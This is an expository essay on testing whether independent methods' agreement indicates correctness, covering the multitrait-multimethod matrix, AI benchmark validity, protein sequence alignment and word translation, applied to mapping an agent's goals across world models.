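Methods that share a bias tend to agree even where they shouldn't. Suppose two teachers have the same favourite pupils and rate them highly on everything, which psychologists call a halo effect. Their ratings of honesty will agree whether or not they are accurate. One teacher's ratings of honesty will also agree with the other's ratings of intelligence, and that can't be because both teachers have observed the same quality. This suggests that we can check agreement without a reference by testing whether the methods agree just as much about different things.

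Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, turned this idea into a systematic test. Psychologists often defended a new measure by showing that it correlated with another measure of the same trait. Campbell and Fiske argued that such a correlation isn't enough, because every score reflects both the trait and the method used to measure it. The method's contribution is called method variance. Researchers who study only one trait, or use only one method, can't tell how much of a correlation is due to method variance.

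### Four comparisons

The test requires at least two traits and at least two methods. Researchers measure every trait by every method and tabulate the correlations between all the resulting scores. Three traits and three methods give nine scores per person and 36 correlations. Campbell and Fiske illustrated the test with a made-up matrix of this size. This is the part of it for traits A and B and methods 1 and 2:

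| | A, method 1 | B, method 1 | A, method 2 | B, method 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, method 1 | (0.89) | | | |
| B, method 1 | 0.51 | (0.89) | | |
| A, method 2 | 0.57 | 0.22 | (0.93) | |
| B, method 2 | 0.22 | 0.57 | 0.68 | (0.94) |

The numbers in brackets are reliabilities, which show how well a measure agrees with itself when researchers repeat it. Campbell and Fiske proposed four criteria for the rest:

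1. Measures of the same trait by different methods should correlate clearly above zero. Here they correlate at 0.57.
2. That correlation should be higher than the correlations between measures that share neither trait nor method, which are 0.22 here.
3. It should also be higher than the correlations between different traits measured by the same method. Method 1 passes, with 0.57 against 0.51, but method 2 fails, with 0.57 against 0.68.
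4. The traits should show the same pattern of relationships whichever methods researchers use. In the full matrix, A and B always correlate more with each other than either does with C.

Meeting the first criterion is evidence of convergent validity, meaning that different measures of the same thing agree. The other three concern discriminant validity, which requires measures of different things to agree less.

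The matrix also roughly shows how much method variance there is. A and B correlate at 0.51 when method 1 measures both, but at only 0.22 when they are measured by different methods. Someone using only method 1 would think the two traits are much more closely related than they probably are.

### What real matrices looked like

Campbell and Fiske collected about a dozen real matrices, and most were discouraging. One of the earliest used data on schoolchildren's personalities that Truman Kelley and A. C. Krey published in 1934. Each child was rated by classmates and took a word-association test. The classmates' ratings of courtesy and honesty correlated at 0.74, almost as high as the reliabilities of the two ratings (0.82 and 0.80). But the ratings correlated with the word-association measures of the same traits at only 0.13 for courtesy and 0.12 for honesty. Of the four most valid traits among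 the eight in the study, only "school drive" correlated more with its own counterpart than with measures of other traits by the other method, and that correlation was just 0.16.

Part of the problem was that the word-association test was unreliable, with reliabilities between 0.28 and 0.42. A noisy measure can't correlate strongly with anything. The standard correction divides a correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. For school drive this gives

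0.16 / √(0.89 × 0.36) ≈ 0.28,

while the correlation between classmates' ratings of courtesy and honesty rises to 0.91. So noise explains some of the low agreement, but the classmates still hardly distinguished between courtesy and honesty.

Apparatus can produce the same effect without human prejudice. In a 1937 study of rats, hunger and thirst correlated at 0.87 when both were measured with an activity wheel. That was as high as the correlation between repeated tests of the same drive on the wheel. Hunger measured with the wheel correlated at only 0.48 with hunger measured with an obstruction box.

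Another study shows that a single correlation can mislead. In interviews, people's attitudes to their fathers and their bosses correlated at 0.64, which seems to support the idea of a general attitude to authority. But attitudes to bosses and to peers, who have no authority, correlated at 0.76 in the same interviews. When the researchers compared the interviews with a checklist of descriptive words, the two methods correlated at 0.40 for attitudes to fathers and −0.10 for attitudes to bosses. The interview results apparently reflected something about how people talk in interviews.

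The best results came from a study in which staff and teammates rated 124 trainee clinical psychologists on 22 traits, and the trainees also rated themselves. For assertiveness, staff ratings correlated with teammate ratings at 0.71, but teammate ratings correlated with self-ratings at only 0.46. Campbell and Fiske give several reasons for the difference, including that the staff had seen the teammates' ratings before making their own. Campbell and Fiske therefore relied mainly on the comparison between teammate ratings and self-ratings. Even in that comparison, trainees' ratings of their own assertiveness correlated slightly more with teammates' ratings of how talkative they were (0.48) than with teammates' ratings of their assertiveness (0.46).

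Campbell and Fiske's examples show that agreement can look respectable by itself but much less convincing next to the right comparison. Their literature search was not exhaustive, so the examples don't establish how often psychological measures fail.

### Reliability, validity and relative validity

Campbell and Fiske define reliability as agreement between two attempts to measure the same trait by methods that are as similar as possible, and validity as agreement between two attempts to measure the same trait by methods that are as different as possible. They regard the two as regions on a continuum. For instance, agreement between two halves of one questionnaire is mostly a matter of reliability, but it's a little closer to validity than agreement between two rounds of the same questionnaire, because the halves contain different questions.

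Checks on a mapping fall on the same continuum. Running de Blanc's search again from new starting values tests reliability. Replacing his measure of error is a slightly more demanding test, and comparing his mapping with one produced by a method that starts from known pairs is a better test of validity. Even then, the two methods are not maximally different if both work from the same two world models.

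Campbell and Fiske didn't think researchers should take a validity correlation at face value, since methods are rarely fully independent. In their made-up matrix, methods 2 and 3 correlate at 0.67 on trait A, compared with 0.57 for methods 1 and 2. But the correlation between traits A and B is also higher for methods 2 and 3, at 0.42 compared with 0.22. The extra agreement about A therefore probably comes from something that methods 2 and 3 share. The important figure is the difference between the same-trait and different-trait correlations, which is 0.25 for methods 2 and 3 and 0.35 for methods 1 and 2.

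Researchers could read the same-trait correlation as an absolute measure of validity only if both the traits and the methods were unrelated. The correlations between different traits measured by different methods would then be zero. But a zero doesn't prove that the traits and methods are unrelated, because a negative correlation between the traits could cancel a positive one between the methods. Campbell and Fiske concluded that researchers can perhaps hope only for evidence of relative validity, meaning that two measures of a trait share something specific to that trait beyond what their methods share.

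### Trouble with statistical models

The four criteria leave a lot to judgement, and later researchers tried to replace them with statistics. Schmitt and Stults, in *Methodology Review*, describe a simple approach that uses three average correlations. In their example, five raters scored workers on four aspects of job performance. Different raters' scores for different aspects correlated at 0.29 on average, which is an estimate of the part common to all scores. Different raters' scores for the same aspect correlated at 0.42, so the part specific to an aspect is 0.42 − 0.29 = 0.13. The same rater's scores for different aspects correlated at 0.52, so the part specific to a rater is 0.52 − 0.29 = 0.23. The remaining 0.35 of the variance is a mixture of noise and anything peculiar to one rater's view of one aspect.

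This calculation only describes the matrix as a whole. To assess individual measures, researchers turned to confirmatory factor analysis, which models each score as the sum of a trait part, a method part and random error. They then search for the values that best reproduce the correlations. The most general version lets traits correlate with each other, methods correlate with each other, and traits correlate with methods. With three traits and three methods, researchers must estimate 42 quantities from only 45 entries in the matrix, counting the diagonal.

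Analysts soon disagreed about what such models showed. Several reanalysed the five-trait version of the trainee psychologists' matrix. Campbell and Fiske had doubted the validity of "unshakable poise". One later analysis kept all five traits distinct, while another, which added a general factor, found only four and cast doubt on "cheerful" instead. Researchers most need help when a matrix neither clearly passes nor clearly fails the four criteria. Schmitt and Stults report that different forms of analysis usually give similar results in the clear cases but different results in these.

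The models often failed to give a sensible answer. In *Confirmatory Factor Analyses of Multitrait-Multimethod Data*, Marsh and Bailey fitted the general model that researchers typically used to 255 matrices from real data, and it produced a proper solution for only 24% of them. In the other cases, the calculation might not settle on an answer, or might give an impossible one such as a negative variance. Faulty data can't be the whole explanation, because the general model did no better on 180 simulated matrices (22%). A simpler model, which represents method effects as correlations between the parts of same-method scores that the traits don't explain, succeeded for 99% of the real matrices and 96% of the simulated ones.

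*Estimation problems in the block-diagonal model of the multitrait-multimethod matrix* describes similar trouble in all but one of 18 published matrices. Its simulations suggest that one possible cause is a lack of identifiability, meaning that several answers fit equally well, as with the four identical rooms. Marsh, in *Confirmatory Factor Analyses of Multitrait-Multimethod Data*, adds that even a successful solution needs careful interpretation, because what analysts label a "method factor" may not mainly reflect the method.

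In *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby*, Marsh, Guo and colleagues (2026) return to Campbell and Fiske's direct comparisons and make them more precise. They use several questions for most traits to correct the correlations for measurement error. They then calculate standard errors for the differences between correlations to test each criterion formally. This method doesn't require dividing every score into trait and method parts.

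The example uses data from 18,047 eighth-grade students in four countries. It covers achievement and four aspects of motivation, such as confidence and career aspirations, in each of five school subjects. The school subjects take the place of methods.

| Comparison | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Same trait, different subjects | 0.43 |
| Different traits, same subject | 0.39 |
| Different traits, different subjects | 0.15 |

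Students' scores for one trait in different subjects correlate far more strongly than scores that share neither trait nor subject, but only 0.04 more than scores for different traits in the same subject, which correlate at 0.39. Marsh and colleagues point out that a researcher interested in subjects could treat the subjects as traits and the traits as methods. The correlation of 0.39 would then be the evidence of validity, and it would be 0.04 lower than the correlation it is compared with. Campbell and Fiske had also said that one researcher's unwanted method effect can be another's trait.

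The correlations behind these averages vary widely by trait. Achievement in one subject correlated with achievement in another at 0.68 to 0.82, compared with 0.17 to 0.38 for aspirations. Standard factor models treat trait and method effects as additive, so they can't detect a method that works well for one trait and badly for another. Marsh and colleagues tested for such interactions and found a significant one. However, all the motivation scores came from the same sort of questionnaire. If some students tend to agree with any statement on a questionnaire, this raises correlations throughout the motivation part of the matrix, and comparing subjects doesn't remove the effect.

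### Fifty-six AI benchmarks

In September 2026, Desai, Truong and colleagues applied a looser version of the test to AI in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*. A benchmark is a set of test items with a scoring rule, and its designers usually say what concept it measures, such as reasoning or bias. The researchers ran 53 language models on 56 benchmarks, which they sorted into four capability concepts and seven safety concepts. They then dropped four benchmarks on which the best models scored barely higher than mid-ranked ones, and four on which scores depended too much on whether a model had followed the required answer format. For each pair of the remaining 48 benchmarks, they calculated how similarly the two ranked the models.

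Capability benchmarks for the same concept ranked the models consistently, but benchmarks for different concepts agreed just as much. Excluding summarisation, which was distinct from the other concepts, average agreement within concepts and average agreement between concepts differed by 0.00 to two decimal places. Consistency within a concept therefore doesn't show that these benchmarks measure it well.

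Desai and colleagues found the same pattern in individual answers. For each pair of benchmarks, they predicted which items a model would get right, first from a single ability score per model and then from a separate score for each benchmark. They measured accuracy as the probability that the predictions rank a correct answer above an incorrect one. Separate scores raised this probability by 0.016 for pairs of reasoning benchmarks and by 0.011 for pairs with one reasoning and one knowledge benchmark. A model's knowledge score was therefore about as useful for predicting its reasoning as a score from another reasoning benchmark.

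Convergence was weaker among safety benchmarks. On average, benchmarks for the same safety concept correlated 0.29 less than benchmarks for the same capability concept, and many of the correlations for refusal, safety detection and bias were close to zero or negative. The benchmarks may still be good. Desai and colleagues decided themselves which concept each one measured, often from vague descriptions, and a concept like bias may cover several things that don't correlate with each other.

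Method variance was easy to find. Scores for racial bias and gender bias from the same benchmark correlated far more than scores for the same kind of bias from different benchmarks, and the average correlations differed by 0.72. Across reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks, the scoring format was a better predictor than the concept of which ones would agree. The clearest division was between benchmarks that use another language model as a judge and the rest. Classmates' ratings of courtesy and honesty also showed method variance.

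One distinction did hold up, between refusal and over-refusal benchmarks. Refusal benchmarks test whether a model declines harmful requests, and over-refusal benchmarks test whether it answers harmless ones. The two correlated at −0.42, so models that did well on one tended to do badly on the other. Designers had created over-refusal benchmarks to measure what refusal benchmarks missed. Nearly all of the main results also held separately for models released before October 2024 and for later ones.

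The result for capability is hard to interpret because, as Desai and colleagues acknowledge, they did not remove the effect of general ability. If models that reason better also know more, accurate benchmarks for reasoning and knowledge would rank them alike. Campbell and Fiske had discussed the same difficulty in a test of mechanical and electrical knowledge that used both verbal and pictorial questions. By one estimate, 61% of the systematic variation was common to all the scores, about 21% came from the form of the questions and about 11% from the subject matter. The common part could have come from a general technical skill or from the multiple-choice format that both forms shared. Campbell and Fiske thought that distinguishing the two would require more varied methods and less closely related traits.

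### A matrix for mappings

No published study seems to have applied this test to mappings between world models. The version below is illustrative, and its numbers are invented. The old model's concepts replace the traits, the correspondence methods serve as the methods, and the new model's states replace the people whom psychologists measure.

Suppose a robot's old model of a large building has the concepts "charger", "exit" and "workbench", and its new model divides the building into several hundred locations. Each correspondence method scores how well every location fits each concept. One method's scores for "charger" are therefore a list of several hundred numbers, which we can correlate with another method's scores for "charger" or for "exit".

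Comparing similarity scores is better than comparing final matches. If a method can match each new location to only one old concept, its matches for "charger" and "exit" can never overlap, so agreement between different concepts would be low even for a useless method. Many methods, such as those that compare geometry, already calculate similarity scores before choosing a match.

Here are two possible results, each for a different pair of methods:

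| Average correlation | First pair of methods | Second pair of methods |
|---|---|---|
| Same concept, different methods | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Different concepts, different methods | 0.65 | 0.15 |
| Different concepts, same method | 0.80 | 0.40 |

Agreement about each concept is 0.70 for both pairs of methods, so it can't distinguish them. But in the first pair, one method's scores for "charger" agree almost as well with the other's scores for "exit". This could happen if both methods give high scores to places the robot visits often, whatever the concept. Only 0.05 of the first pair's agreement is specific to the concept, compared with 0.55 for the second pair. The first pair also fails the comparison with different concepts scored by the same method (0.70 against 0.80), while the second pair passes it.

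The first pair's result doesn't prove that its mappings are wrong. The charger, exit and workbench might all be near the main entrance, and then their correct scores would also be similar. General ability complicates the benchmark results in the same way. Campbell and Fiske advised researchers to include at least two traits they expect to be unrelated, and the old model can help to choose them. If it places the charger and the exit at opposite ends of the building, their scores in the new model should probably not rise and fall together. The old model may be wrong about this too, but it gives researchers an expectation to compare the scores with.

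### Decoys and scrambled models

One control is a decoy, which shows how much agreement the methods produce by themselves. A decoy is an extra concept for which a good method should find no match, such as a set of old locations chosen at random. If two methods agree at 0.60 about where the decoy belongs in the new model, their agreement of 0.70 about the charger is weak evidence that they have matched it correctly. The decoy should resemble the real concept in ways that might mislead a method. For example, if the robot visits the charger often, it should visit the decoy locations equally often.

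The other control keeps the real concepts but scrambles the new model, so that there is no longer a correct mapping to find. Statisticians have long used a related check on ordinary matrices. Schmitt and Stults describe a procedure by Lawrence Hubert and Frank Baker that assigns the trait and method labels to the scores at random and recalculates the averages, to see how often random labels produce a same-trait correlation as high as the real one. But shuffling labels only tests whether the pattern could be due to chance. To detect a bias shared by two methods, researchers have to run the methods again on the scrambled model.

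The result of scrambling depends on what it leaves intact. Suppose two methods agree only because both match walls with walls. If the scrambling destroys the walls too, the agreement disappears, and the methods appear to have found a real correspondence. A scramble that keeps the walls but shuffles the connections between the other locations would preserve the agreement, showing that it came from the walls. Each suspected shortcut therefore needs its own scramble, one that preserves the feature the shortcut relies on, and the agreement that survives estimates how much that shortcut contributes.

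Agreement that survives isn't necessarily a bad sign, because a shared landmark, such as the window in the ring of rooms, may be reliable.

### A bias about one concept

The matrix can detect a bias that affects many concepts, because such a bias also raises agreement between different concepts, but it cannot detect a bias that all the methods share about a single concept. The invented numbers below show two possible ways to divide the second pair's agreement about the charger.

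| | Mostly correct | Mostly a shared error |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement common to all concepts | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Agreement because both found the charger | 0.55 | 0.05 |
| Agreement because both made the same mistake about the charger | 0 | 0.50 |
| **Same concept, different methods** | **0.70** | **0.70** |
| **Different concepts, different methods** | **0.15** | **0.15** |

Only the two rows in bold are observable, and they are identical. In both cases the methods share something specific to the charger beyond what they share in general, which is what Campbell and Fiske meant by relative validity. The test can't determine whether that something is the charger's true location.

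In the corridor, for example, all three methods match ends with ends and so place the charger at new 5 instead of new 4. They also correctly place the left end at new 1. They therefore agree perfectly on each concept and keep the two distinct, so they pass the test even though they send the agent to the wrong place. The kind of interaction that Marsh and colleagues test for would help if only one method had this bias, because its answer for the charger would differ from the others', but it doesn't help when every method has the same bias.

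A well-chosen decoy could expose this error. Suppose the list of concepts also included "the right end of the corridor". The old model puts the right end and the charger in the same position, so each method receives the same input for both concepts and must return the same answer. The methods would agree as much across the two concepts as they do on either one, and the test would fail. The failure would show the designers that the methods can't distinguish what they want from something that used to coincide with it.

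But somebody has to think to list the right end separately. Campbell and Fiske noted the same limit for traits. Researchers can show that a measure of trait A overlaps little with their measures of B and C, but they can't reliably conclude anything from this about traits they left out.

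## Experiments that checked agreement against a known answer

The multitrait-multimethod test can expose a bias that two methods share, but it can't measure how often methods that agree are correct. That requires cases with a known answer, and biologists have thousands of them. Biologists use computer programs to match up the parts of related proteins, and the programs often disagree. For some proteins, the measured shape of the molecules supplies a reference mapping. Since 2005, several groups have used such cases to test whether agreement between programs predicts accuracy.

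### Proteins as a test case

A protein is a chain of amino acids, called residues, which biologists write as a sequence of letters, one per residue. Related proteins descend from a common ancestor, but mutations have since replaced some residues, removed others and inserted new ones. An alignment program places the sequences one above another and adds gaps so that residues with a common origin fall in the same column. The result is a mapping from each residue of one protein to a residue of another, or to nothing.

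There are about 9 × 10⁵⁸ ways to align two sequences of 100 residues, even though the residues have to stay in order. Two programs are therefore very unlikely to return the same wrong alignment by chance. But a shared bias could easily make them do so, because most programs reward matches between similar residues, penalise gaps, and build the alignment in an order set by a "guide tree", a rough family tree of the sequences.

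Most reference alignments come from the proteins' three-dimensional structures, which often stay similar long after the sequences have diverged. If two residues occupy the same place when one structure is laid over the other, they probably correspond. *Who Watches the Watchmen?* (Iantorno, Gori and colleagues, 2012) values these references because they are independent of the alignment programs, but notes that some collections also rely on sequence comparisons. Structural references mainly cover the parts of proteins that evolution has preserved best. The alternative is to simulate evolution, which makes the correct alignment certain, but the simulated sequences may be unrealistic.

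### Overlap between programs

*Automatic assessment of alignment quality* (Lassmann and Sonnhammer, 2005) introduced two scores that need no reference alignment. Both treat an alignment as a set of matched pairs of residues. The overlap between two alignments is the number of pairs they share, divided by the average number of pairs they contain. The average overlap score is the mean overlap across all pairs of alignment programs, and it estimates how hard a set of proteins is to align.

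The second score rates a single alignment, A, by how much support its pairs have. If there are m alignments in all, and n(s) of the others contain the pair s, the multiple overlap score is

Σ n(s) / (|A| × (m − 1)),

where the sum runs over the pairs in A and |A| is their number. Suppose three programs align two sequences of four residues each:

| Program | Matched pairs | Multiple overlap score |
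|---|---|---|
| A | 1–1, 2–2, 3–3, 4–4 | 5/8 = 0.63 |
| B | 1–1, 2–2, 3–4 | 4/6 = 0.67 |
| C | 1–1, 2–2, 4–4 | 5/6 = 0.83 |

Both other programs found A's first two pairs, neither found 3–3, and one found the last pair, so A's score is (2 + 2 + 0 + 1)/8. C gets the highest score because it leaves the disputed residues unmatched. But if A is correct, the best alignment gets the lowest score, because A loses credit for a correct pair that no other program found.

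Lassmann and Sonnhammer tested how often the scores mislead in practice by making 12 alignments for each of 2,534 sets of proteins and comparing all 30,408 with reference alignments. The average overlap score correlated with the programs' average accuracy at 0.81 or more on every collection of references. The table gives the results for the multiple overlap score and, for comparison, norMD, an older score computed from a single alignment.

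| Collection | Multiple overlap: correlation with accuracy | norMD: correlation with accuracy | Multiple overlap: ranking the 12 alignments (0.5 is chance) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BAliBASE | 0.76 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| PREFAB | 0.87 | 0.56 | 0.80 |
| SABmark, superfamilies | 0.86 | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| SABmark, twilight zone | 0.78 | 0.54 | 0.70 |

Agreement predicted accuracy well, and clearly better than norMD did. However, the correlations compare alignments of different proteins, so they partly reflect that programs agree more and make fewer mistakes on easy proteins. Choosing between several mappings for the same two world models is more like the ranking in the last column. Agreement also helped with that ranking, but less, especially on the two harder collections.

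The scores can also serve as a filter. When Lassmann and Sonnhammer rejected every set of proteins with an average overlap below 0.8, they caught between 96% and 100% of the poor sets, those on which accuracy was below 80%. How far to trust the sets that pass also depends on how common poor sets are. Suppose that 190 sets out of 200 are poor, and that the filter passes 4% of the poor sets and all ten good ones. Nearly eight poor sets would then pass, and they would make up over 40% of the sets that pass.

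Lassmann and Sonnhammer produced the 12 alignments with only seven programs, running one in four ways and another in three. So agreement was informative even among closely related methods. This may be mainly because all the programs were fairly good, but these results can't show whether that was the main reason.

### Keeping only the shared pairs

Agreement can also help to find the reliable parts of a mapping. In a second experiment in *Automatic extraction of reliable regions from multiple sequence alignments*, Lassmann and Sonnhammer (2007) ran 12 alignment programs on BAliBASE. Their algorithm selected a group of programs with many pairs in common, kept the pairs that the whole group found, and left everything else unmatched. They then measured what share of the kept pairs was correct.

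In the hardest part of BAliBASE, about half of each program's pairs were wrong, compared with about a quarter elsewhere. Keeping only the shared pairs raised the proportion that were correct by 25% to 100%, with the largest gain in the hardest part. Pairs were already reliable when three of the 12 programs had found them.

The drawback was that more residues had no match, especially in difficult proteins. Across the parts of BAliBASE, the share of residues that still had a match correlated at 0.98 with the average accuracy of the original programs. Lassmann and Sonnhammer argue that this trade-off is often worthwhile, and would rather match 60% of residues with 95% accuracy than 90% with 75% accuracy. Out of 100 residues, the first option gives 57 correct matches and 3 wrong ones, while the second gives about 67 correct and 23 wrong.

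Merging the alignments into one complete alignment seems to help less. According to *An nf-core framework for the systematic comparison of alternative modeling tools* (2025), one widely used merging procedure gives results about as accurate as its inputs. Agreement may be more useful for finding the doubtful parts of a mapping than for correcting them.

An agent could use a partial mapping if it had a safe way to handle the unmatched states, such as asking its designers about them. But if the state that matters to the goal is unmatched, the mapping doesn't transfer the goal at all.

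### What the distance between two answers proves

Schwartz, Myers and Pachter, in *Alignment Metric Accuracy* (2005), measured accuracy with a distance that also applies between any two alignments. It counts the residues, in both sequences, that the alignments treat differently. For sequences of n and m residues,

d(A, B) = n + m − 2 × (pairs in both) − (residues unmatched in both).

In the example with three programs, A and B treat residues 3 and 4 differently in both sequences, so the distance between them is 4 out of a possible 8. A and C are 2 apart, and B and C are 3 apart.

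The measure obeys the triangle inequality, meaning that a detour is never shorter than the direct route. If R is the reference, then

d(A, B) ≤ d(A, R) + d(B, R).

Since A and B are 4 apart, they must have at least 4 errors in total, so at least one of them must have 2 or more. This holds whatever the correct answer is, but it doesn't show which of the two has more errors.

Closeness between two alignments gives no similar guarantee about their errors. Two identical alignments are equally far from the reference, but the inequality only requires their errors to add up to at least zero, so that distance could be anything. In the corridor, the three methods that sent the agent past the charger returned the same incorrect transferred utilities.

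The proven minimum can also be far below the actual error. On the SABmark collection, the programs CLUSTALW and MUSCLE treated only 38% of residues the same way, so their average error rate had to be at least 31%. The average error rate measured against the references was 62%.

Closeness may still be a useful guide to accuracy, even though it doesn't prove that an alignment is correct. Schwartz and colleagues measured how similar each alignment was to the closest one from another program. They used two versions of SABmark to which its makers had added unrelated proteins, which, like the decoys in the previous section, should be left unmatched. In these versions, closeness strongly predicted accuracy. When all the proteins were related, closeness acted more like an upper limit on accuracy. Alignments far from every other were nearly always inaccurate, but those close to another could be good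 or bad. This is plausibly because programs match unrelated proteins haphazardly but tend to make the same mistakes on related ones.

Schwartz and colleagues therefore suggest discarding an alignment if no other program's alignment is close enough to it. They acknowledge that the procedure has "no mathematical guarantees". It would discard a correct alignment if every other program was wrong.

Their averages for all of SABmark also show how a shared design can inflate agreement. AMAP-4 is their own program, AMAP, with a different setting.

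| Program | Closest other program | Similarity to that program | Similarity to the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Align-m | AMAP-4 | 68.7% | 67.0% |
| CLUSTALW | AMAP | 39.5% | 37.0% |
| MUSCLE | AMAP | 43.9% | 39.2% |
| T-Coffee | AMAP | 56.6% | 50.1% |
| ProbCons | AMAP | 67.2% | 51.1% |

Similarity to the closest neighbour overstates accuracy by 2 to 7 percentage points for the first four programs and by 16 for ProbCons. By this measure ProbCons looks almost as good as Align-m, but it is much less accurate. Schwartz and colleagues built AMAP by modifying ProbCons, which probably explains much of the extra similarity.

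### Reading the sequences backwards

Landan and Graur, in *Heads or Tails* (2007), proposed a check that needs only one alignment program. Researchers reverse every sequence, align the reversed sequences, reverse the result and compare it with the ordinary alignment. The direction of reading can't affect which residues have a common origin, so any difference between the two alignments reveals an arbitrary choice.

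Such choices are common because several alignments often tie for the best score. A program usually reports one from an extreme end of the range of tied solutions, and one from the opposite end when the sequences are reversed. Reversing the sequences serves the same purpose as renumbering the rooms did for the ring. Landan and Graur note that parts of an alignment with tied solutions are at most half as reliable as parts with a single best solution.

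Landan and Graur tried three programs on 130 smell and taste receptors from fruit flies. The forward and backward alignments shared only 52% of residue pairs with ClustalW, 54% with MUSCLE and 61% with ProbCons. These differences also affected conclusions that biologists draw from alignments, such as family trees. Trees built from the two ClustalW alignments with a standard statistical method had 120 conflicting branches, 74 of them statistically significant, and neither alignment alone would have revealed the conflicts.

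That experiment had no reference alignment, so it measured only consistency. In 2008, Hall used simulated evolution to compare the heads-or-tails score with true accuracy. Iantorno and colleagues report that the two correlated at 0.87 to 0.98, depending on the program, but that the score tended to be too high. A score can be excellent for ranking alignments and still overstate the accuracy of each one. For example, if the scores were 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 when the accuracies were 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, the correlation would be perfect even though every score was 0.2 too high.

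Some overestimation is expected because the program scores matches and gaps by the same rules in both directions, so a rule that causes a mistake in one direction will often cause the same mistake in the other.

Iantorno and colleagues describe an extreme case, a procedure that centres every sequence. Given sequences of five and three residues, it matches the shorter one to the middle three residues of the longer one. Reversing the sequences doesn't change this alignment, so the procedure gets a perfect score even though it ignores the residues' identities. No serious program works like this, but Iantorno and colleagues worry that developers might tune their programs to the test, which would make it less informative.

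### When the better program scores worse

Iantorno and colleagues also warn that methods may be "consistently wrong", and that alignment programs have too much in common to count as independent. If a new program solved a problem that all the existing ones share, that improvement would give it a low agreement score.

Suppose four old programs and a new one each match 100 pairs. All five agree on 80 pairs, which are correct. On the other 20, the old programs all make the same mistake and the new one is right.

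| | Accuracy | Multiple overlap score |
|---|---|---|
| Each old program | 80% | 0.95 |
| New program | 100% | 0.80 |

Choosing the alignment with the most support would mean choosing one from an old program. Keeping only the pairs that several programs share would also keep all 20 wrong pairs and remove the correct alternatives. Lassmann and Sonnhammer recommend using as many different alignments as possible. More programs help if they don't share the old ones' mistake, but adding four of the old kind would leave the new program's score at 0.80 and raise the old programs' scores to 0.975.

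### Varying the assumption behind the error

Comparing runs can expose an error only if its cause varies between them. GUIDANCE, a program for finding unreliable parts of alignments, aligned the same sequences many times with different guide trees and rated columns as reliable if they kept reappearing. In *GUIDANCE2*, a paper on a later version of the program, Sela, Ashkenazy and colleagues (2015) examined the incorrect columns that GUIDANCE had rated as reliable. Many were in regions with long gaps. The guide tree had varied between runs, but the penalty for opening a gap had stayed the same, so errors caused by the penalty could appear every time.

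GUIDANCE2 varies the gap penalty as well as the guide tree, and uses the heads-or-tails method to sample tied solutions. By default it produces 400 alternative alignments. Agreement among these alignments correlated with accuracy on two collections of structural references and three of simulated proteins, with coefficients of 0.81 to 0.90. Varying all three factors worked better than varying any one alone. The gap penalty mattered most on BAliBASE and the guide tree mattered most on the simulated collections examined, so researchers could not have known in advance which assumption to vary. Sela and colleagues also needed references to find the errors that had received high confidence scores.

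Edgar (2022), in *Muscle5*, went further in varying the alternatives. His program changes the probabilities it uses for matches and gaps by up to 25%, as well as the order in which it joins the largest groups of sequences. The resulting alignments are about equally accurate on average, so there is no reason to prefer one beforehand. Agreement among them correlated with accuracy at 0.80 for proteins and 0.84 for RNA. Edgar acknowledges that the approach fails if an alignment stays the same under all these changes and is still wrong.

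His study of RNA viruses contains a clear case of unanimous error. He took two alignments of the same virus sequences, made with identical settings except for the guide tree, and ran six programs that infer family trees on each. All six produced the same branching order for the main groups of viruses from the first alignment, and all six agreed on a different order from the second. At least one of the two orders must be wrong, but most of the programs reported high statistical confidence in both.

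Researchers with only one of these alignments could have taken the agreement of six programs as strong support. But all six programs depended on the same alignment, as Avery's tests depended on the same purified extract. Edgar found the problem by varying the input to all six programs. Adding a seventh program would have left the input unchanged. For mappings between world models, the equivalent would be to relearn each one from different data, or with a different learning method, before running the correspondence methods.

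A shared criterion is harder to vary because it defines the programs' goal. Most widely used alignment programs are designed to maximise the sum-of-pairs score, which adds up how well each pair of sequences matches. Serok, Polonsky and colleagues (2026), in *A deep learning–based score to evaluate multiple sequence alignments*, generated 1,600 alternatives for each of 634 reference alignments. The alternative with the best sum-of-pairs score was often not the one closest to the reference. If programs became better at maximising this score, they would agree more often without necessarily becoming more accurate. Serok and colleagues trained a neural network that was better at picking the most accurate alternative, but training it required reference alignments.

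### Word translation

Translating words between languages is closer to the mapping problem in AI, because the methods match the embeddings of two separately trained systems. Dictionaries supply the reference. *An Analysis of Euclidean vs. Graph-Based Framing for Bilingual Lexicon Induction* (Marchisio, Park and colleagues, 2021) compared two methods that start from known word pairs. Procrustes rotates one language's embeddings to fit the other's and then finds the nearest word. Graph matching pairs words in a way that preserves the similarities within each language, without assuming that a rotation exists.

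With 100 known pairs, Procrustes translated only 3.6% of English test words correctly into German, while graph matching translated 45.8%. Marchisio and colleagues then ran each method in both directions, English to German and German to English. They kept the pairs on which the two directions agreed and used them as known pairs in the next round, for ten rounds in all. Accuracy rose to 61.3% for Procrustes but only to 47.2% for graph matching.

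The improvement in Procrustes suggests that the agreed pairs were right much more often than the other early guesses. This evidence is indirect because the scores measure the final translations, not the agreed pairs. The two directions also use the same method and the same embeddings, so their agreement is not really agreement between independent methods.

Procrustes can drop a pair that doesn't fit the rest, but graph matching keeps every pair it receives, so a mistake that both directions agree on becomes permanent. Graph matching improved to 50.2% when Marchisio and colleagues gave it only a random selection of the agreed pairs at first and added more in each round. An agent that used agreement to extend a mapping step by step would also need a way to withdraw earlier matches.

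### From proteins to goals

None of these experiments transferred a goal, and they differ from goal transfer in several ways that limit what they can show about it. The most important difference is what makes a mapping correct. Two residues correspond if they descend from the same ancestral residue, and evolution left traces of that descent in the sequences that the programs read. In goal transfer, the correct mapping depends on what the designers meant by "the right end", which may have left no trace in either world model.

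Even for proteins, the correct answer can depend on the purpose. Iantorno and colleagues give the example of residues that play the same role in two proteins but evolved separately. Matching them is right for a biologist who studies structure and wrong for one who studies ancestry. The charger and the end of the corridor pose the same kind of choice. Even perfect agreement between programs on the match for one purpose would provide no evidence about the match for the other.

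The experiments also measure average accuracy over many residues, while a goal may depend on one state. Getting 95% of pairs right is excellent for most uses of an alignment, but a mapping that accurate could still send the agent to the wrong place if the goal depends on one of the mismatched states. The states most affected by a change of world model are probably among the hardest to match, and Lassmann and Sonnhammer's results suggest that methods would often disagree about them. That disagreement would usefully warn the agent that a match is uncertain, but it wouldn't show which match is correct.

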